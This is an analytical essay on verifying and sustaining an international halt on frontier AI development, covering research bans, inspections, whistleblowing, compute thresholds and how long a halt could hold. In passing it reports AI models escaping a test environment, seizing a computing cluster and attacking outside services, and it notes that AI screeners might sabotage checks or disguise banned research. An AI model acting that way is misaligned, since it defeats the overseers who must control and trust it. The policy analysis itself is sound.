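If restrictions cut research effort by 90 to 99 percent and progress slowed in proportion, algorithmic efficiency would improve by 1 to 12 percent a year instead of tripling. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing 90 percent of them could reduce progress by much less than 90 percent. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, efficiency would still improve by 12 to 42 percent a year.

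It also matters who continues the research. If 1 to 10 percent of 5,000 people did, that would be 50 to 500 people, about the size of the group that may be critical to frontier development. A government that wanted a secret programme would try to recruit the people in that critical group. The estimate is therefore more useful for judging how much the open, commercial field would shrink than for judging what a determined state could still do.

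### Three kinds of violator

Scher designs his checks with three kinds of violator in mind. A government might run a secret project with its own hidden data centre and professional security. Known AI companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, have the most skill but generally obey the law. Academics and other researchers with few resources might continue out of conviction, though he expects them to progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all.

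He lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target. Five of them, such as public warnings from national leaders, prevent violations but don't detect them.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, pre-publication review |
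| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, training data and inference |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Securing algorithms and the models that can do AI research |

### Checks inside known companies

AI companies could keep running existing models during a halt, so inspectors would know where many of the skilled people worked. Scher suggests stationing auditors there full time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Nuclear inspectors can watch physical equipment, but an engineer making an old model cheaper to run looks much the same as one designing a new training method, because both write code at a screen.

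Auditors couldn't read all of that code. Scher would have an AI system screen it, together with experiment logs and research documents, and report only what is relevant to compliance, which would protect the company's other secrets. Auditors would still need proof that the company had submitted everything. They would also have to trust the AI system, even though someone might trick it or it might try to sabotage the checks.

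Researchers in these organisations would also register their plans in advance and submit their results before publishing them. Registration mainly catches honest mistakes, because people who intend to cheat wouldn't register. But it also makes cheating harder to excuse, since the leaders of an unregistered project could hardly claim they had misunderstood the rules.

Pre-publication review can keep a method from spreading, but only after researchers have discovered it. If reviewers refuse publication, those researchers also learn that the method is important.

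Inspectors could look for hidden research by testing finished models. If governments hold compute and methods fixed, new models should stop getting better, so an unexplained improvement suggests that someone has found a new method. Scher regards such a result only as a reason to investigate. Nobody can yet predict accurately how capable a training run will make a model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Hernandez and Brown found that even minor changes to a training schedule can have effects larger than 10 percent, so a gain of that size could easily go unnoticed.

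Better training data may be the largest source of progress, and it would be even harder to police. Patel and Han found that data had contributed more than model design to recent efficiency gains, at least in small models. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-written text developers use or which subjects their data covers, but concedes that regulators may struggle to define a prohibited improvement. The methods for proving which data went into a model also need more research.

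### Finding a secret project

To detect secret projects, Scher relies mostly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Projects with more people are more likely to leak. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, a team of ten has about a 10 percent chance of exposure, and a team of three hundred has about a 95 percent chance.

Governments could raise those odds. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and Scher suggests paying them as well. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues had also considered payments, but warned that they might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

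Inspectors could also find people who know about a project by interviewing former AI researchers about their work since the ban began, with an official from the researcher's own country present if necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Employment records would help inspectors decide whom to interview. If thirty engineers from one AI company all took vaguely described jobs at the same military institute, for example, inspectors could interview them first.

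But an interviewer can't easily tell whether someone is lying. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not shown that the tests screen people reliably. Scher would use them only to prompt further investigation.

Inspectors who suspected a particular building could ask to visit it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. MIRI's draft is weaker because every such inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory, though the veto would arouse suspicion.

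Even after the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Officials could watch the site during that time and search departing vehicles. Staff inside could still delete their code in minutes, though they would find it much harder to hide a hall full of chips. These inspections would therefore work better against illegal data centres than against illegal research.

Scher notes that AI research leaves little physical trace beyond its data centres and chips, and that it needs relatively few chips. He considers a cluster of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. Methods that show their value only at scale would require bigger and more visible experiments. A secret team might also want to train its final model in a large declared data centre, where inspectors could catch it by checking the training code for unfamiliar methods. A government with its own large hidden data centre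 could avoid that check.

Some lone researchers would publish their results because they believed in open science, and inspectors could find them by reading what appears online, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors scientific papers. A researcher who worked alone on ordinary hardware and published nothing would escape nearly every check on Scher's list. Scher and colleagues accept that research on an alternative to current AI might need only a few people and commonly available computers.

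### What the precedents show

MIRI cites several cases in which governments or scientists restricted dangerous knowledge. Most of these restrictions limited who could learn of a discovery but did little to stop people from making it.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material secret by default. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, because it applies from the moment someone works the information out, even if they have no connection with the government. This is a useful precedent for MIRI, whose Research Controls division would have to classify ideas that come from private companies. But the Act deals with what people do with their knowledge, so it can't prevent a physicist from making a restricted discovery by accident.

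The doctrine may be unconstitutional. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Scher and colleagues, the case might have let the Supreme Court decide whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech, but the government dropped it as moot. Once the secret was out, a ruling could no longer make a practical difference. An American ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same unanswered question.

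The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 goes further in one respect, because it lets the government forbid inventors to use their inventions as well as disclose or publish them. This power applies when someone seeks a patent that could affect national security. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents over the decades. Forbidding use could keep an inventor from building on a discovery, which is close to what MIRI wants. But officials learn of an invention only when the inventor applies for a patent, and by then it already exists. AI companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

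Until 1996, US export rules treated cryptography as a military product. Scher and colleagues describe the rules as a way to prevent wider private development and use. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says the government's attempt in the 1990s to control advanced encryption programs ultimately failed. Both descriptions can be true, because the rules made cryptography harder to share across borders for some time but could not permanently keep it from private users.

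The best precedent for stopping discovery is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The guidelines covered doing the experiments, not just publishing them. However, compliance was voluntary, and the prohibition applied to a small part of a field that otherwise continued.

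AI researchers might agree to some restrictions too. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing can mean much less than a ban, and thousands of other employees didn't sign. Still, a ban would be easier to enforce if many of the people it affected wanted it, because they would be more willing to report violations.

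In late 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked AI companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research, after their models had helped find weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to Geo News, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause in their joint response. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. A government can evidently put pressure on a few companies it knows well, but Goldwasser's objection would apply to any research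 ban that did not cover every country capable of the research.

### Free inquiry, unclear boundaries and surveillance

Many scientists would object to a research ban on principle, because it would punish people for studying and sharing ideas. It could also discourage lawful work, since a cautious university might avoid any project that an inspector could misunderstand. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt can't last without a research ban, because better algorithms would make the compute limits ineffective.

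That reply should persuade someone who already accepts that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic and that a halt has to last for decades. It is much less persuasive to people who expect a shorter slowdown to be enough, or who think society can adapt. It also doesn't settle how a court would rule on free speech.

A second objection is that nobody can clearly define the banned work, since safety research and work on narrow applications can both make general AI more capable. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could ask the Research Controls division whether a project was allowed. Scher thinks software could make these reviews much faster than ethics reviews of medical research.

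Faster answers would help, but where the rule draws the boundary also affects how well inspectors can do their job. If the rule banned all new AI training, inspectors could look for the patterns of power and memory use that distinguish training a model from running one. A ban on only the training methods that advance general AI would require them to understand what each experiment was for. Scher warns that most realistic rules would be of the second kind. MIRI wants to keep its restrictions narrow to protect useful science, which makes them harder to verify.

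The objection to surveillance is the most serious of the three, because a government could use some of the proposed checks against political opponents or against scientists whose results it disliked. Inspectors might put monitoring software on researchers' work devices, make them work in secure rooms without their phones, and send undercover agents to offer them illegal jobs. Scher acknowledges the risk of this kind of abuse and says that some mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards.

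Scher and colleagues argue that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. They also note that governments already watch their citizens, inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear publications. To limit abuse, they suggest sharing control among several countries, defining each power narrowly and requiring transparency.

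These safeguards would be easier to enforce in countries with independent courts and a free press. In a country without them, a domestic agency that keeps files on researchers would face few limits, and foreign governments that depended on it to enforce the ban might be reluctant to complain. The comparison with a race also matters less when choosing between a strict research ban and a milder one. It makes sense to begin with protected whistleblowing, which Scher considers minimally invasive, and to use methods such as sting operations only where there is specific evidence.

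### AI systems that do the research

Most of these checks depend on watching people, which makes less sense as AI systems take over more of the research.

IFP reports that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform humans at making AI training faster when given the same amount of time. In a more open-ended test, the models proposed and tested ideas on an unsolved AI safety problem and improved performance by 97 percent. Two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their research by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR estimates that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks in 2032.

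IFP also notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Automation may therefore have added less than the individual results suggest. But the leading labs already employ thousands of skilled people, so AI assistance has to be very good to speed them up noticeably. A research ban would remove most of those people from AI research, so AI systems would be useful to a violator with a small staff even if they did no more than replace the missing experts.

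Scher's estimate of 1 to 10 percent is a prediction about how people and companies would respond to criminal penalties, but a copied AI model has no career to lose and doesn't have to leave a job that inspectors are tracking. If AI systems let ten people do the work of three hundred, the chance that a whistleblower exposes the project in the earlier example also falls from about 95 percent to about 10 percent, unless one of the AI systems reports it.

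Inspectors would therefore have to monitor inference as well as training. A rough calculation shows how much inference they could miss. Suppose an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s runs a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token. Generating one token takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP. If the chips achieve a tenth of their peak speed, they produce about 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 400 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each.

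Four hundred copies of a model would be less useful than 400 top researchers, because the copies would tend to produce similar ideas and any experiments would use chips that could otherwise run them. The best models may also be too large for such a cluster, or their owners may keep them secret. Even so, the limit of sixteen chips looks much less safe once those chips can supply research labour as well as train small models.

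In declared data centres, Scher would have software check a model's prompts, tool use and output text for banned research. Many AI companies already screen their models' work for other prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Users, or the models themselves, could also disguise banned research as something permitted.

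Scher suggests that people may object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. That is probably true of an AI working alone in a laboratory. But most inference serves ordinary users, and screening all of it would mean examining their private conversations. Automated screening that passes only suspicious cases to a person would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it.

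Companies don't fully control their own models either. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The models weren't conducting banned research, but the incident shows that inspectors can't rely on even an honest company's account of what its chips are doing.

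Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed keeping a model's parameters inside a secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This could work for models that companies have never released, if the companies' security is good enough, but not for models that people have already downloaded. They also suggested training AI systems to refuse to break international agreements, and thought this would probably be feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of research. But anyone with a copy of an existing model could keep using it, or try to train the refusal out of a new one.

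A stricter approach would allow AI chips to run only approved models. Scher compares this to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which have a poor record. To keep future models from doing AI research, he suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of their training data and reject any model that scored too well on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks this ability, and these rules would come too late for the models that labs already use.

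Much of the technology is not ready either. Scher and Thiergart warned in November 2024 that most of the methods they examined would need years of development, and Scher's 2026 survey still lists monitoring chip use among the methods that need substantial research. IFP wants the US government and industry to start now by building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify.

Such a data centre would help with declared chips, but Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Until AI can do the research itself, a violator needs both experts and compute, so inspectors can find the project by detecting either one. After that, the violator needs only compute. MIRI proposed the research ban partly so that governments wouldn't have to search for ever smaller clusters of chips, but once AI can do the research, they could enforce the ban only by finding those clusters.

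## How long a halt could hold

Suppose that when a halt begins, training a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP with the best existing methods. A plain limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold until better methods cut the requirement to 10^24. Under MIRI's whitelist, anyone using new methods would have to stay below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and so wait until the requirement fell to that level.

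The erosion formula converts the disputed rates of progress into the number of years a halt could hold. In the table, "slowed to a tenth" means a tenth of the old pace on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold yearly gain becomes a gain of about 26 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in compute before the halt | Limit | Years at full pace | Years if slowed to a quarter | Years if slowed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
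| 3× | 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 |
| 3× | 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 | 33.5 | 83.8 |
| 10× | 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 10× | 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| 60× | 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| 60× | 10^22 FLOP | 2.2 | 9 | 22.5 |

If research continues at full pace, the halt fails within nine years in every row. Cutting the compute limit a hundredfold only doubles how long the halt lasts, whereas slowing research to a tenth of its pace makes it last ten times as long.

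It is uncertain whether a ban could slow research that much. If progress is proportional to research effort, a 90 percent cut in effort, the weaker end of Scher's forecast, would be enough to produce the figures in the last column. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, the two limits would last only about 6 and 13 years with the same cut, assuming efficiency was improving tenfold a year before the halt.

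### A starting figure nobody can check

The 10^26 FLOP in this example is an assumption that nobody can test without building the system a halt is supposed to prevent. The next table varies this figure, with research continuing at full pace.

| Compute needed when the halt begins | Years to 10^24 at 3× | Years to 10^22 at 3× | Years to 10^24 at 10× | Years to 10^22 at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 | 6.3 | 1 | 3 |
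| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 | 8.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 8.4 | 12.6 | 4 | 6 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 12.6 | 16.8 | 6 | 8 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 25.2 | 29.3 | 12 | 14 |

The last row uses Davidson's 2023 median estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI, as reported in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. The estimate looks far too high now that models trained with a tiny fraction of that compute do a growing share of the leading labs' research. At the other extreme, every entry is zero if the reader of MIRI's post who suggested 10^20 FLOP is right.

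The uncertainty would matter less if governments had a more modest aim. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want to prevent any model better than the existing ones, and the starting figure would then be roughly the compute needed to train today's best model. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes is well beyond the current frontier, but it doesn't know how far.

Both tables also assume that nobody has a large hidden data centre. About 6,400 H100s running at half their peak speed perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a government that hid that many could train the system with existing methods. A government with a thousand hidden H100s could do the same once the compute requirement fell 6.4-fold. That would take 1.7 years if efficiency triples each year, or 17 years if the halt slows research to a tenth of that pace. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could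 find a cluster of that size. The length of a halt may therefore depend more on how small a cluster inspectors can find than on the treaty's limits.

### Whether the requirement stops falling

The compute requirement must have some minimum, although the formula lets it fall forever. A fixed limit below that minimum would hold indefinitely. In the example, the minimum would have to be above 10^24 FLOP for the higher limit to hold indefinitely, or above 10^22 FLOP for the lower one.

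Scher and colleagues expect that algorithms can still improve a lot, because today's models need far more data than people do. This is good evidence that better learning algorithms exist, since human brains run one, but it is evidence about data, whereas a FLOP limit restricts computation. In the scaling law that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, a larger model can reach the same loss with less data, so developers can reduce the data they need by using more compute on each token. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and may also use more computation to learn from less data.

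A more direct approach is to roughly estimate the brain's own computation. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one H100. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain would perform around 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. *GATE* takes the same total from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra. By coincidence, the total equals MIRI's Strict Threshold.

If the estimate is right, human-level learning is physically possible within the largest training run that MIRI would allow. That doesn't mean that people will find the algorithm, or that superintelligence would need no more compute than a human. The estimate also leaves out evolution, which gave newborns a brain already organised for learning. Researchers also disagree about the brain's computing speed by factors of ten or more.

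Cotra doubted that a human lifetime's worth of compute would be enough to train a transformative model. In a passage quoted in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, she noted that even a median estimate a thousand times higher implied a substantial chance that developers could already have trained one with less compute than the largest run of 2019. That run, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP. Her objection is a good reason to think the methods of 2019 were inadequate, but it is much weaker evidence about the methods people might find during a halt lasting decades.

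The minimum could also be far below 10^24. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human brains seem "drastically undertrained". If the best balance between compute and data in AI models also applies to brains, a brain would ideally learn from about 10,000 times more data than a person sees in a lifetime. A smaller network trained on more data could then use less computation to match a person. The paper concludes that the best algorithms would probably be far more than ten times as efficient as a brain on most tasks.

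That conclusion holds only if brains follow the same scaling laws as current models. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* assumes that the brain uses a fundamentally different learning algorithm, and argues that there is no reason to expect those laws to apply to it. If so, we can infer little from the 10,000-fold figure. But people can clearly miss large efficiency gains for years, and nothing suggests that evolution found the best possible learner, so there is little reason to treat the brain's compute as the minimum.

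*GATE* caps further efficiency gains at 100,000-fold from 2025, a number it calls "highly speculative". It chose this cap partly because algorithms had become about 10,000 times more efficient since 2014 and another 10,000-fold gain seemed more likely than not. A gain of that size would reduce the compute needed in the example from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP. The full 100,000-fold would reduce it to 10^21, well within reach of sixteen H100s. So even this ceiling on efficiency would not protect a halt unless the dangerous system initially needed much more than 10^26 FLOP.

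Diminishing returns might help more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers gains of twofold and eightfold a year, which come to a thousandfold and a billionfold over a decade, but also says that software progress could slow before reaching any absolute limit. If each further gain took much more research than the last, the few people still working illegally would fall behind the rates in the table. Governments can't count on this, because efficiency has kept improving quickly so far.

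### Progress that governments cannot undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of catastrophically dangerous models. Losing track of existing chips is rated only "difficult" to reverse, since governments could still search for them.

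Delaying a halt shortens the time it can hold, because algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Each year of ordinary progress before the halt shortens it by one year if research then continues unrestricted, or by ten years if the halt slows research to a tenth of its ordinary pace. For example, if ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a dangerous system tenfold each year, a halt that slows research to a tenth of that pace and limits training to 10^24 FLOP would last twenty years if it began when the system needed 10^26 FLOP. It would last only ten if it began a year later, when the system needed 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators could make up for the delay by cutting the limit tenfold, but enforcing the lower limit would require finding much smaller clusters.

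Barnett writes that some research restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI progress for more than "a few months". The first table seems to allow more time, since even 60-fold yearly progress takes over a year to defeat the higher limit. The two differ largely because they assume different goals. In three months, the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.3-fold at a threefold yearly rate and 2.8-fold at a 60-fold rate. A government trying to hold capability steady would notice this quickly. It would have longer if it only wanted to block a system that still needs a hundred times the compute limit, provided its estimate of that gap is right.

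Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. A card with a tenth of an H100's capacity performs about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If training such a model initially takes 10^26 FLOP, the card could do it in a year after about ten years of threefold annual efficiency gains, or less than five years of tenfold gains.

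A halt that fails once may be impossible to restore. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a developer makes many copies of a model during training. Even an honest government could struggle to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return before passing it, so he recommends acting early. He suggests tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and talking to China. These steps cost little compared with a halt and would make one easier to start. But none of them slows research on algorithms, so the progress he considers almost impossible to reverse would continue while governments prepared.

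### Compute growth as a clock

A halt could also fail because governments stop finding it worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume, so each wants enough time to discover the other's cheating and restart its own programme.

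In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats on the first day takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The capability gap and both countries' starting methods are the same in each case. But Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a country that cheats later has more chips and can do more research each month.

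The rest of the model concerns the price of deterrence. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A cheat that the other country catches in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of catching it in time reaches about 32 percent. If inspectors make findings at an average rate of m per month, they catch a cheat within w months with probability

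1 − e^(−mw)

To reach 32 percent, the monitoring rate m must be at least 0.383 / w, so a shorter window w requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

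| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

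The pause in Gan's example is scheduled to last 36 months, which limits the figure for cheaper monitoring to 31.8 months. By then, too little of the pause remains for a secret advance to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

These dates aren't forecasts, since Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. When he uses the catastrophe risks from his own model of AI development, cooperation is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. He also looks at one review of the agreement at a time, and countries that expected to keep renewing it might find cooperation easier. The example treats overtaking a frozen rival as a decisive victory, but in the same calibration a leader that waited out the full three years would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts.

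Gan's standard for deterrence is also too low for supporters of a halt. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still succeeds 68 percent of the time. That level may be enough to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but MIRI fears that a single success could be fatal. To reduce a cheater's chance of success to 5 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make about 0.25 findings per month, more than four times what the countries would pay for.

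The dates are less useful than the general lesson that an agreement can become harder to maintain as chips accumulate, even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. In Gan's analysis, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months if the stock of chips stopped growing. Illegal research would also make the agreement harder to maintain, because a cheat could use better methods as well as more chips.

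MIRI's draft lets factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors track the chips. Scher and colleagues considered stopping production and destroying existing chips, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Davidson suggests a middle course, freezing the supply of chips, and Gan's model gives another reason for it.

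### The decades MIRI has in mind

Scher and colleagues say a halt might have to last "potentially decades", and their draft has no expiry date. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, and governments would also want years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. If a shorter halt turned out to be enough, leaders could end it early.

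The proposal calls for governments to keep the restrictions until the alignment field has a record of success over several years and there is agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Until then, member countries would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

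Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a halt could last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods or someone would get around the ban. Preventing this forever would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They want a halt to last several decades so that biotechnology can make some people much more intelligent, in the hope that those people could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. If the technology works only on embryos, the first of these researchers would need around twenty years to grow up.

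Under the formula, a limit of 10^24 FLOP in the original example would hold for thirty years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 17 percent a year. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would allow about 36 percent a year. Keeping a thousand hidden H100s harmless for that long would require a rate of no more than about 6 percent.

If progress is proportional to effort, Scher's forecast implies that efficiency would grow by at most 12 percent a year if it had been tripling annually, or 26 percent if it had been growing tenfold. A thirty-year halt is therefore possible, but only if the ban works about as well as Scher hopes, the dangerous system is a hundred times over the limit at the start, and AI systems don't replace the missing researchers. A ten-year halt is much easier. At the higher limit, it could hold with efficiency growing about 58 percent a year, whereas Plan A needs growth of no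 more than 40 percent a year for its own ten years.

In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that stopping AI gets harder every month and that their plan assumes governments act soon. They argue that if governments wait, the alternatives would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

Governments have occasionally kept an arms agreement for this long. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 with no end date, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. But training a banned AI model, unlike building a banned missile, would get several times cheaper every year, so inspectors enforcing a halt would have to get better at finding small clusters just to keep the same level of protection.

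Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. The two main threats they name are countries that never join and secret state projects in countries that do. If such a project seemed close to success, leaders might have to choose between trusting the agreement to stop it and withdrawing from the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.
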